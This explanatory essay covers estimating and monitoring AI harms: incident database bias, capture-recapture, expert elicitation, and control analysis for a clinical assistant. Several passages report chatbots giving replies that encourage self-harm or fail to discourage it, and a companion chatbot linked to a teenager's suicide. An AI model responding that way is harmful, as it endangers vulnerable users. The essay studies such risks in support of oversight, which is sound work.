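Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Most of these African incidents involved deepfakes, scams and fraud.

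Some of this gap must come from lower use of AI. But the two collections cover the same continent over the same months, so the threefold difference between their shares must come from how people and software collect the reports, not from differences in use or harm. For example, the AI Incident Database's team searches African news outlets and fact-checking services, which may explain its higher share. It may also explain some of the deepfakes, since fact-checkers look for fake videos rather than wrong doses.

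Iradukunda calls the gap structural, because the collections depend on public reports and much harm never becomes public. The collections are especially likely to miss harm that is diffuse or that happens inside an institution few outsiders see, and a clinical assistant's mistakes would fit both descriptions.

Researchers can measure this kind of bias when they have an independent count to compare with the news, but nobody has one for AI harm. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compares German news reports of landslides with two international databases. Southern and Western Europe had more than their share of the news and South-Eastern Asia had less. The shortfall was mostly in middle-income countries, with little in the poorest ones, so a forecaster can't assume that coverage falls steadily with income.

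### Equal counts, unequal harm

The number of incidents in a collection has three parts:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × chance of being recorded

Two countries can therefore have identical records and very different harm rates. In this invented example, people in each country use the same system 10 million times in a year:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 1 per 100,000 uses | 10 per 100,000 uses |
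| Harmful events | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of being recorded | 20% | 2% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 20 |

The actual rate in Country B is ten times higher, but dividing recorded incidents by the number of uses gives 2 per million for both countries.

A count of zero can mislead even more, because it looks like good news. Suppose the ministry's staff use the assistant 1.2 million times in a year and no collection has an entry about it. The ministry had considered two harm rates, which would mean 12 or 1,200 serious injuries. If each injury has the same small, independent chance of being recorded, the chance of no records at all is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number of records. The last column assumes that the ministry began by thinking the two rates equally likely:

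| Chance that an injury gets recorded | Chance of no records with 1,200 injuries | Chance of no records with 12 injuries | Probability of the lower rate after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0006% | 89% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 99% | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% | 99.9% | 53% |

A year without reports practically rules out the higher rate if one injury in 100 gets recorded, but if one in 10,000 does, it raises the ministry's probability that the lower rate is correct only from 50% to 53%. So the ministry needs at least a rough idea of how likely an injury is to be recorded before it can learn anything from an empty record.

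### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues list the steps an event must pass to reach a public database. In a clinic they might go like this:

1. **Detection.** The patient gets worse, and somebody notices.
2. **Attribution.** The clinical officer suspects the assistant's advice, not the disease.
3. **Recording.** Someone writes this down, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure.** The record reaches a person willing to report it.
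5. **Capture.** A journalist covers the case and a database picks up the article.
6. **Scope.** The case fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses multiply across the six filters. If half of the remaining cases pass each filter, 1 in 64 reaches the database. If a fifth pass each one, only 1 in 15,625 does, which is worse than the bottom row of the table above.

Very few of these filters have a measured pass rate. Mengesha and colleagues cite American surveys between 2005 and 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Fraud victims know that they lost money, but a patient who received the wrong drug may never find out, and so may never report it.

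Reporting is incomplete even in aviation, which inspired the AI Incident Database. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. It also cites interviews with pilots in Greece, who said fear of blame, stigma and career damage keeps people from reporting incidents. A clinical officer who followed bad advice from an AI system has similar reasons not to report it.

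The filters favour sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who have money and can make themselves heard. As an example of what the filters leave out, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

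The ministry could estimate the chance that it records an injury with capture–recapture, a method epidemiologists borrowed from counting wildlife. It needs two separate searches for the same injuries. Say the clinics' incident log contains 30, telephone calls to every patient find 40, and 10 are on both lists. The log contains 10 of the 40 the callers found, or 25%, so the true total is probably about 30 ÷ 0.25, or 120. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. If both searches miss patients without phones, the true total is higher.

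The same method won't work with the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, because both draw largely on the same news. An injury that no newspaper covered will be missing from both.

### From a vague worry to a countable question

"Is the assistant getting more dangerous?" can't be answered with a count. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that the analyst first write a monitoring question with four parts, shortened to SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For the clinics, the question could be "Among patients whose clinical officer uses the assistant during a visit, how many per calendar year suffer a serious injury because of its advice?" The subject and the opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm.

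The wording of the question affects which reports a search finds. If very few reports match the whole question but many match part of it, the question is probably too narrow. A search for teenagers who died after using a chatbot will miss adults who died in the same way and teenagers who survived.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, and assigns each estimate to a tier according to the evidence behind it.

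| Tier | Source of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A direct count from an authoritative source | Crash reports that US law requires from operators of self-driving cars |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Surveys, web traffic and a company's usage figures |
| 3 | Experts who give a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match |
| 4 | None: the analyst abstains | A range that spans more than a factor of 100 |

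The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases belong in the second tier. They provide a minimum, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record.

Abstaining from a forecast is appropriate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or when experts can't agree. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it shows where someone needs to collect data. They abstained on wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches. The United States had only a few documented cases a year, while federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches over several years. Nobody had a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them.

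The ministry's range of 12 to 1,200 injuries spans a factor of 100, which is exactly the cut-off. This cut-off is a convention, and it suits published estimates better than purchasing decisions, because even a wide range is sometimes enough to make a decision.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The framework's main case study concerns US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The question is how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, include a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

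No authoritative count existed, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to the estimated number of weekly American chatbot users, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Based on OpenAI's tests of its models, they assumed that 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

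| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Separate cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By these estimates, total harm rose because far more people were using chatbots, but harm per conversation nearly halved. (The paper has the final division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is right.) Someone who read only the first row would miss this fall and conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of rising exposure and falling harm per exposure "mitigating". They call a trend "escalating" if both rise, "concentrating" if fewer people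 are exposed but each faces more harm, and "receding" if both fall.

The "mitigating" label gets a weight of 59%, against 10% for "escalating" and 32% for no classification. These weights allow for each harm estimate being wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The weights are rough because those factors are rough judgments.

The weakest assumption is that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, may respond quite differently. The 60% from OpenAI's tests is based on what it called challenging conversations, so it may overstate how often ordinary ones went wrong. An overstatement of the same size in both years would not change the trend, but it would make the 4 million too high.

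The database entries also needed a lot of cleaning. The search of the OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2025 entries in the AI Incident Database covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, but nearly all of these came from two entries about general patterns. Using the total unchecked would have made harm appear to rise at least 5,000-fold.

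### When a trend survives poor reporting

If the chance of being recorded is the same in both years, it cancels out:

recorded in year 2 / recorded in year 1 = harmful events in year 2 / harmful events in year 1

If staff record a constant share of injuries, a rise from 20 to 40 recorded injuries means that injuries have doubled, whether that share is 1% or 50%. Dividing by the growth in exposure then gives the change in the harm rate. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals.

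The method works best for self-driving cars. American operators must report certain crashes, and the regulator recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate of reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The mileage is an estimate, but operators had the same legal duty to report crashes in both years.

Without such a duty, the chance that an incident is recorded can easily change. If staff go from recording 1% of injuries to recording 2%, reports double even though patients are no worse off. The chance of news coverage can change too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research showing that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while accidents became rarer. Measuring air safety by news stories would therefore have missed some of the improvement.

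*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that growing public interest brings in more reports of AI incidents, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The paper suspects, without measuring it, that under-reporting outweighs the added reports by a wide margin, which would make AI look safer over time than it is.

Incident counts can also change because of how incidents are collected. The OECD replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries to match. Until that work is complete, a jump in the count around that date may reflect the new software. In the AI Incident Database, seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents, and one of its editors supplied 23%, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The count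 could therefore change because one person stopped contributing.

One remedy is to track each kind of harm's share of media coverage, as the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* does for themes such as child safety and cyberattacks. This cancels out a general rise in interest in AI, but not a surge of interest in one theme. A theme's share can also fall while the harm grows, because other themes are getting more coverage.

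The ministry has more control over its own log than over the news. It should start the log several months before the launch and keep the form, the definitions and the reminders to staff unchanged afterwards. If it trains everyone to report injuries the week the assistant launches, reports will go up, and nobody will know whether the assistant or the training caused the increase.

### Finding the cases that matter

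A ministry can't read 9,000 incidents, and most have nothing to do with clinics. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a research system that picks out a few incidents relevant to a new product. The system is built from 2,034 AIAAIC incidents and 10,443 AI products listed on the website Product Hunt. It automates part of choosing past cases, but it has the same reference-class problem as any other way of choosing them.

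The language model GPT-4o first describes each product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The system then scores each pair:

relevance = σ(β₁*m*₁ + … + β₈*m*₈ + β × text similarity + *b*)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 otherwise. Each β is a weight learned from examples, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The type of technology had the largest of the eight weights, followed by the field of use. The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores, along with an invented scenario for the new product.

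Some of the matches are not obvious. For a digital wallet, the system picked a case in which users of a companion chatbot could see other people's private conversations. A simple search for similar wording picked a dispute over an image generator's training data.

Tang and colleagues asked 21 people with AI experience, mostly graduate students and researchers, to assess a product's risks before and after using the system. The participants rated their later plans higher on all 11 measures, but the study had no control group, so an hour spent thinking about risk might have raised the ratings just as much. Their comments on what was missing are more useful. They wanted to know which country's laws applied, whether vulnerable groups such as children were affected, and what safeguards were already in place. One pointed out that a privacy incident may not be relevant to a company that already has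 its users' consent. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response.

The performance figures look impressive but depend heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the relevance labels for the 50,000 training pairs and also compared the system's choices with those of the simple text search. It chose the system's result in 86% of comparisons, and in 85% for products that appeared after the training data ended. With the new features the figure rose to 91%, but GPT-4o's instructions for judging had also changed, so the gain may not come from the features. One of the researchers judged 50 comparisons by hand and another verified the answers, which matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases.

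I would therefore read the learned weights as GPT-4o's judgments of relevance. Country ranked 19th of the 21 features and vulnerable groups ranked 15th, although participants had asked for both. For a clinic, who the patients are and which institutions protect them could matter more than the type of technology. Nobody tested whether the incidents RiskLens selects resemble what later goes wrong with a product, which is what a forecaster would most want to know. I would use RiskLens to search for incidents and ignore its scores.

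### What a single case can show

One well-documented failure refutes the claim that such a failure can't happen, however biased the collection it comes from. The report can also show the steps that led to the harm, which a failure rate doesn't show.

Jiao and colleagues describe a 2025 case at a Baltimore-area high school in which an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Detectors sometimes confuse objects, but the harm was serious because no person had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. A clinic without a pharmacist has the same gap, because the clinician's prescription goes straight to the patient.

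Jiao and colleagues also describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. They note that this could have happened without any single message crossing a safety limit, so a test that checks replies one at a time could miss this kind of harm. A review of individual outputs would also miss a similar problem, an officer who gradually stops questioning the assistant.

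How much we can learn from an incident depends on who investigated it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The study's author identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the organisation, largely because regulators had published detailed investigations. Most entries in the AI Incident Database are based on news reports that lack this detail. Since the database's editors began tagging official responses from developers and operators, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

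Readers of incident reports can also disagree about the cause. Two of Jiao and colleagues' researchers independently coded how each system had failed. They agreed only moderately, and the team treats those results as provisional. The two had the most trouble telling a system used in the wrong setting from one that broke the rules, and a ministry often needs to know which it was.

Case reports could still improve the ministry's pilot. A pharmacist, a nurse and a clinical officer could read 20 of them, trace each failure step by step, and ask what would have stopped it in their own clinics. If nothing would have stopped it, they can write a test case for the pilot, such as a fluent recommendation of a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, on a day when only one person is on duty.

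## What expert judgment can add

The pharmacist, nurse and clinical officer who read those incident reports will also form opinions about how often the same failures would happen in their own clinics. Without counts, those opinions are evidence, though people can be both confident and badly wrong about frequencies. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' judgments as probabilities. Risk analysts have used it for nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, where they cannot wait for data.

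### From an opinion to a distribution

The organisers start by writing questions that have definite answers, even if nobody knows them yet. For example, they might ask "Of 100 cases in which the assistant recommends a dangerous dose in a clinic with one clinical officer, how many doses reach the patient?" rather than "How risky is the assistant?"

Each expert then answers alone, because the first person to speak in a meeting tends to sway the others. The expert gives a low figure with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a middle figure that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and a high figure with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. People who dislike percentiles can use beans instead. In the World Bank's *Bringing informative priors into your experiment*, respondents spread 20 beans over a grid of possible results, so two beans on "10 to 15 points" mean a 10% chance.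 Beans suit a district workshop without computers, but with 20 beans each one stands for 5%, so they can't show a 1% chance of disaster.

How a question is asked can change the forecast. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt randomly varied four features of their survey. Most made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the on-screen slider covered a wider range. A slider from 0 to 100% would therefore be a poor way to ask about an injury rate that might be 1 in 100,000. A list that rises by multiples (1 in 100,000, 1 in 30,000, 1 in 10,000) would be better.

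Next, the experts see each other's estimates and explain their own. A pharmacist may know that the district stocks only one strength of a drug, which rules out a whole type of dosing error. Each expert then revises their estimates in private. The discussion is meant to spread information, and the result should include any disagreement that remains.

Finally, the organisers need a set of test questions whose answers they know, or will soon know, but the experts don't. For the clinics, they might ask how many days the district was without amoxicillin last year, or what share of 200 audited prescriptions had a dosing error.

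### Weighting two experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the best-known method for weighting experts by their test answers. It gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the truth as often as they should and, among those, to the ones whose ranges are narrow.

If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of true answers will fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high one. Call these expected shares *p* and the shares actually observed *s*. With *N* test questions, the calibration score is

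C = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this bad through luck. A second score, for information, measures how concentrated the expert's ranges are compared with a flat spread over all plausible answers. The weight is the product of the two. In this invented example, two experts have answered ten test questions:

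| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, above it | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.68 | 0.028 |
| Weight | 96% | 4% |

Expert B gave narrow ranges, and half the true answers fell outside them. The organisers then ask how likely it is that more than 10 of 100 dangerous doses would get through in a one-officer clinic. Expert A says 80% and Expert B says 2%. The panel's answer is 41% with equal weights and 77% with Cooke's weights.

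But ten questions are too few for this much confidence in A. If two more of the true answers had fallen inside B's ranges, one that had been below its range and one above, B's calibration score would rise to 0.31 and B's weight to 48%. Cooke's method often drops experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, which makes the jump even larger. A ministry that can manage only ten test questions would do better to give everyone equal weight and use the test mainly to show the experts how overconfident they are before they answer the real questions.

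### How well experts predict trials

Economists have tested experts' judgment by asking them to predict results of randomised trials that they could not yet know. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), nearly 10,000 people did a simple online task under 18 conditions, such as a bonus, a comparison with other workers or a payment to charity. The researchers showed academic experts three of the results and asked them to predict the other 15. Of 314 experts contacted, 208 gave complete forecasts.

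The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the true results and missed by 5% on average, against 8% for a typical individual. It was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, and averaging only five forecasts brought a large improvement. Experts with higher academic rank, more citations or publications on the topic were no more accurate, and full professors were, if anything, slightly worse than junior ones. Undergraduates, business students and online workers were worse at guessing the size of the results but ranked them just as well.

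That experiment also gives some support for using test questions. People who did well on one condition did better on the others, and this link was more than three times as strong among non-experts as among experts. Test questions may therefore be most useful for choosing among nurses, students and administrators whose skill nobody has measured, and less useful for ranking specialists.

A larger record has since accumulated on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of studies before reporting them. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed its first 100 projects, with 53,298 forecasts and results for 66 projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, though the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. Expertise in the field again brought no gain in accuracy. More confident forecasters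 were less accurate, which is a reason not to let the surest voice in the room settle the ministry's estimate. (In the 2016 experiment, confidence had been a mildly good sign among students and online workers.)

A ministry often needs to know only which of two options is better. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis used 9,295 forecasts that 863 academics made about seven experiments in Kenya, Jordan, Sweden and the United States. For each of 161 comparisons, Otis drew random groups of different sizes and checked whether each group's average forecast was higher for the policy with the larger effect.

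| | One expert | Ten experts | Thirty experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 65% right | 82% | 86% |
| Cash or information to raise COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden | 55% | 95% | nearly 100% |

Most of the gain from adding experts comes by the tenth. Adding more only brings the group's answer closer to what the whole profession believes, even if that belief is wrong. If most experts had believed that information would work better than cash in Sweden, a panel of thirty would have been wrong almost every time. A panel of thirty engineers who all think that staff read warnings carefully has the same problem, and their close agreement would look like strong evidence.

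These are mostly economists' forecasts of the average effects of things that happen often. They don't show that anyone can forecast a rare injury. The advice to ask several people, average their forecasts, and ignore their titles seems to apply here too.

### Optimistic officials and gloomy academics

Forecasts in development economics also tend to err in a direction that depends on who is forecasting. In Sierra Leone, the government and the World Bank gave 118 villages grants of about $5,000 each and training in how to choose projects democratically, while another 118 villages received neither. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) reports the results 11 years after the launch. Local infrastructure and trade had improved by 0.20 standard deviations, two thirds of the earlier gain. Institutions, including trust and inclusion, had improved by only 0.06 standard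 deviations. Among the 126 experts who forecast these results in advance, Sierra Leonean policymakers were too optimistic, academics were generally pessimistic, and opinions on institutions varied widely.

In a trial with 200 firms, Colombia's government paid for management advice to help firms export. Seven senior policymakers, a group of academics and the firms themselves were all too optimistic, expecting the advice to make firms more likely to export. The estimated effect was a fall of half a percentage point, with a range from a 9-point fall to an 8-point rise. Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager (2025), in *Bayesian Impact Evaluation With Informative Priors*, also found some negative effects a year later.

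The Colombian researchers then took a weighted combination of the forecasts and the data. The data on whether firms exported at all were clear enough to outweigh the forecasts almost completely. Export values varied enormously between firms, and those data were so noisy that the combined estimate stayed close to the original forecasts. A small pilot will likewise provide little information about rare injuries, so the ministry's final estimate will mostly reflect its experts' opinion. The ministry should therefore record that opinion carefully before the pilot starts.

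People also adjust their forecasts unevenly when they see new results. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a school programme, saw invented results two points better or worse than they had expected, and answered again. Policymakers' first forecasts were more optimistic than researchers' and covered narrower ranges, though policymakers knew less about the programmes. All three groups changed their forecasts more after good news than after bad, and gave too little weight to how precise the results were.

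As in partial pooling, an imprecise result should count for less. A person who follows the rules of probability moves from the old estimate towards the new result by the fraction

k = old variance / (old variance + variance of the new result)

Suppose an official expects the assistant to prevent 30 treatment failures per 10,000 visits, with a standard deviation of 10, and a new study's estimate is 10. If the study's standard error is also 10, its weight, *k*, is a half and the official's new estimate should be 20. If the standard error is 30, *k* is a tenth and the estimate should fall only to 28. Someone who ignores the study's precision might estimate about 24 in both cases.

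In the experiment, these two habits could leave people expecting an effect almost 10% larger than the rules allow, and a range 31% too narrow. Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval, so a pilot report should put the number of visits beside every result. But the study dealt with benefits, and officials may well react more strongly to an injury than to a disappointing enrolment figure.

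### How much a local opinion weighs

Officials give local advice a lot of weight. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked 172 policymakers and aid staff to choose repeatedly between two imaginary programmes, each with an evaluation result attached. Policymakers would accept an effect on school enrolment 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. They preferred a programme with evidence from another region over one tested in their own country only if its effect was 5.8 points larger. The median effect of 36 cash transfer programmes was 5.1 points, so policymakers gave one recommendation about as much weight as the entire effect of a typical programme. *What policymakers want* (2026) cites earlier work similarly suggesting that local relevance can matter as much as rigour.

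It is less clear whether local experts deserve that weight. Benhima and Bolliger, in *Do Local Forecasters Have Better Information?*, compared professional forecasts of inflation and growth in many countries. Foreign forecasters revised their figures about 10% less often than local ones, and their errors were up to 9% larger, apparently because they had less precise information. This local advantage is small, but it could be larger in a clinic, because people abroad can download inflation figures but can't see the pharmacy's stock book. In 2022, Otis registered a study of forecasts of development trials, *Local forecasts of development interventions*, which could have helped answer this question, but its registry page still lists no results.

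### Extinction forecasts and the limits of a track record

Forecasters have put the most effort into estimating the chance of human extinction, the least observable harm from AI. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months forecasting catastrophes and trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion, and a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to basic differences in worldview. The forecasts are four years old and predate today's leading models, so they are now mostly of interest as a record of how far discussion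 narrowed the disagreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor, writing on AI as Normal Technology, argue that a group's better record on other questions is not a reason to trust its forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of everything. F reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G calls a one-in-a-million event a 1% event. G is wrong by a factor of 10,000 about some risks, yet the two records look almost identical. If the questions' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one in a hundred, and the penalty on each of those is tiny. With a logarithmic score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F scored better. With the Brier score (the average squared error), it would take about a trillion.

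Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster stands to lose more by underestimating a small risk than by overestimating it, and one who gives 0% to something that then happens loses infinitely many points. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that someone unsure whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million has good reason to report the higher figure. Averaging forecasts doesn't correct this bias if most forecasters lean the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they do, because AI research attracts people who believe AI can change the world, and people who worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

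The figure of a hundred million questions comes from a test in which F and G answer different questions, nearly all of them about ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, and every true probability lay somewhere below 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart. G would expect ten of the events to happen and F about five, and about five would happen. So people can detect overestimates of rare events when they have a thousand comparable rare events to check. The argument still holds for extinction because no such set exists.

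The ministry could test its panel's forecasts for clinics against later injury reports. It could ask the panel for the chance that each of 200 clinics will report a wrong-dose injury in each of the next six months, which gives 1,200 forecasts of a fairly rare event. If the probabilities add up to 40 and the clinics find 4 injuries, the panel is overestimating the risk, or the clinics are missing injuries.

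A reader of the essay also objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a political view rather than a claim about probability. Defenders of such forecasts point out that the alternative to a number is usually a word such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently and no later event can prove wrong.

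Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that when a model gives a very low risk, the chance that the model is wrong may matter more than its estimate. This applies to clinics too. Suppose a careful calculation gives 1 injury per million uses, but there is a 2% chance that it missed something and the true rate is 1 per 1,000. The expected rate is then about 21 per million, nearly all of it from that 2% chance. Experts can only guess at the 2%, but leaving it out assumes it is zero.

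### Splitting the question

Very few people know both how language models fail and how rural clinics cope, so Ireri and colleagues propose using two groups of experts. AI specialists would estimate what a model can do and how that might change. Local health, infrastructure and conflict specialists would estimate what would follow in their own country. For the severe risks that most interest the researchers, the local specialists might judge how many people could misuse dangerous biological information, how easily a population could be manipulated, and which institutions would be missing if harm spread.

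For the clinical assistant, different experts estimate the two parts of the harm rate. AI specialists estimate how often the model gives dangerous advice, and nurses and pharmacists estimate how much of that advice would reach a patient. Neither group has to guess about the other's subject, and readers can see which estimate is more uncertain.

AI specialists can estimate how often the model gives bad advice, and local nurses can estimate how often staff would catch it, but the two estimates affect each other. Staff catch an absurd dose more easily than a plausible one, so the share they catch depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes. An AI specialist in London may not know that nurses in the target setting type in abbreviations the model has never seen. The two groups should therefore exchange material before they give numbers. The specialists could send 30 real examples of bad advice,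 the nurses could send 30 real notes, and each group would then make its own estimate for those cases. This takes a few days and removes the worst of the problem.

### Who counts as an expert

Ireri and colleagues say the main weakness of elicitation is bias in who qualifies as an expert. The forecasting studies suggest that job titles are a poor guide to expertise. When the question is what share of errors staff would catch, a pharmacist who corrects prescriptions every day has seen more relevant cases than a professor of medicine, and the test questions would let the pharmacist demonstrate that knowledge.

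Some countries have only a handful of specialists. Ireri and colleagues suggest turning to respected local research centres, running cheaper versions of the procedure, holding workshops offline where the internet is poor, and getting AI expertise from recent publications or paid consultations abroad. A panel of five is enough to get much of the benefit of averaging. A more serious problem is that the specialists may not be independent. Five who trained under the same teacher and sit on the same national committee may supply little more than one opinion. In a small country, the only people who know the product may work for its supplier, and the organisers should have them present facts to the panel without voting.

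A language model could join the panel. It has read far more than any person on it and can answer at any hour. The organisers should give it the same test questions as the other members, and choose questions whose answers nobody had published when its developer trained it, since otherwise the test would measure memory. They should also count ten runs of one model as a single expert, because the runs share the same gaps. Those gaps will include facts that nobody has written down, such as which supervisors never answer their phones, unless somebody types them in.

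### Planning for several futures

In scenario planning, planners describe several plausible futures and check whether a proposed response would work in each. The method does not produce probabilities. Ireri and colleagues recommend it where money is short because it needs little more than people and a room. They also want local communities to take part so that the scenarios match how people live.

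The ministry's response to a bad update, for example, might be to send every clinic a text message telling staff to stop using the assistant. Planners could test it against four futures:

- The supplier replaces the model overnight, and the new one gives wrong doses for children.
- A storm cuts the mobile network in two districts for a week.
- The supplier goes bankrupt and its helpline closes.
- An epidemic triples the number of patients, and staff stop reading messages.

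The text message works in the first scenario and perhaps the third, but fails in the second and fourth, however likely those are. A paper instruction on the wall, telling staff what to do when the assistant's advice looks wrong and nobody answers, would work in all four.

Scenario planning can also bring out harm to people who never use the software. Ireri and colleagues mention AI-written falsehoods that reach offline communities by radio, text message or word of mouth, and decisions that outsiders make about a population using AI tools that nobody there can see. An exposure estimate based on the number of users would leave out all these people. Scenario planning handles slow decline badly, though, because a story needs events, and it is hard to write one about officers gradually checking fewer doses.

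### Tracing the controls

System-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts use it to work out how the people, machines and regulators meant to keep a process safe could fail to do so, even when every part works as designed. They name the harm to prevent and diagram who controls whom and what information each controller gets back. They then list the ways each control could go wrong (it could be missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon) and look for causes.

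One of the ministry's clinics has a single clinical officer and intermittent electricity. The assistant checks each prescription. When the officer overrides a red alert, a supervisor at the district hospital is supposed to review the case and phone back the same day. The ministry can suspend the assistant if the supervisors' monthly reports show a problem. The harm to prevent is a patient taking a dangerous dose.

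| Control | How it fails | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant warns the officer | The power goes out before the reply arrives | A screen with no warning looks the same as a safe prescription |
| The assistant warns the officer | The power returns and the warning appears an hour late | The patient has left, and the officer is busy with someone else |
| The supervisor phones about an overridden alert | The supervisor is on leave and has no deputy | The case stays on the list as "open", like any case due that afternoon |
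| The ministry suspends the assistant | Clinics with the worst power send their records last | The monthly total leaves out the worst clinics and looks normal |

No component is broken, so testing the model or inspecting the tablet would find no fault. The patient is hurt because two ordinary events, a power cut and a period of leave, remove the two checks, and because the system shows a missing check the same way as a passed one.

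The analysis suggests several repairs. The screen can show "not checked" until a reply arrives. A printed list of the dozen drugs that need a second look can be used even when the power is out. An alert that nobody has reviewed after 24 hours can go to a named deputy. The ministry can treat a clinic that sends no records as a warning sign. Ireri and colleagues recommend this kind of fail-safe design for places where it is unsafe to rely on a person stepping in. They would also weight each safeguard by the probability that the state will carry it out, so naming a deputy should count for little if nobody is likely to do the job.

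The method is expensive and depends on what the analysts know. A team that has never worked in the clinic might not account for the supervisor being on leave. It would help to have the officer, the supervisor and whoever maintains the generator check the drawing.

### When to do without a number

Suppose the power is off for 20% of visits and the supervisor is away on 30% of days. If the two are unrelated, both checks are missing in 6% of visits. If the storms that cut the power also keep the supervisor at home, the figure could be as high as 20%. Finding the true figure would take months, and the "not checked" message is worth adding either way. When a repair is easy and makes sense at any plausible rate, tracing the controls is a better use of the experts' time than estimating the rate.

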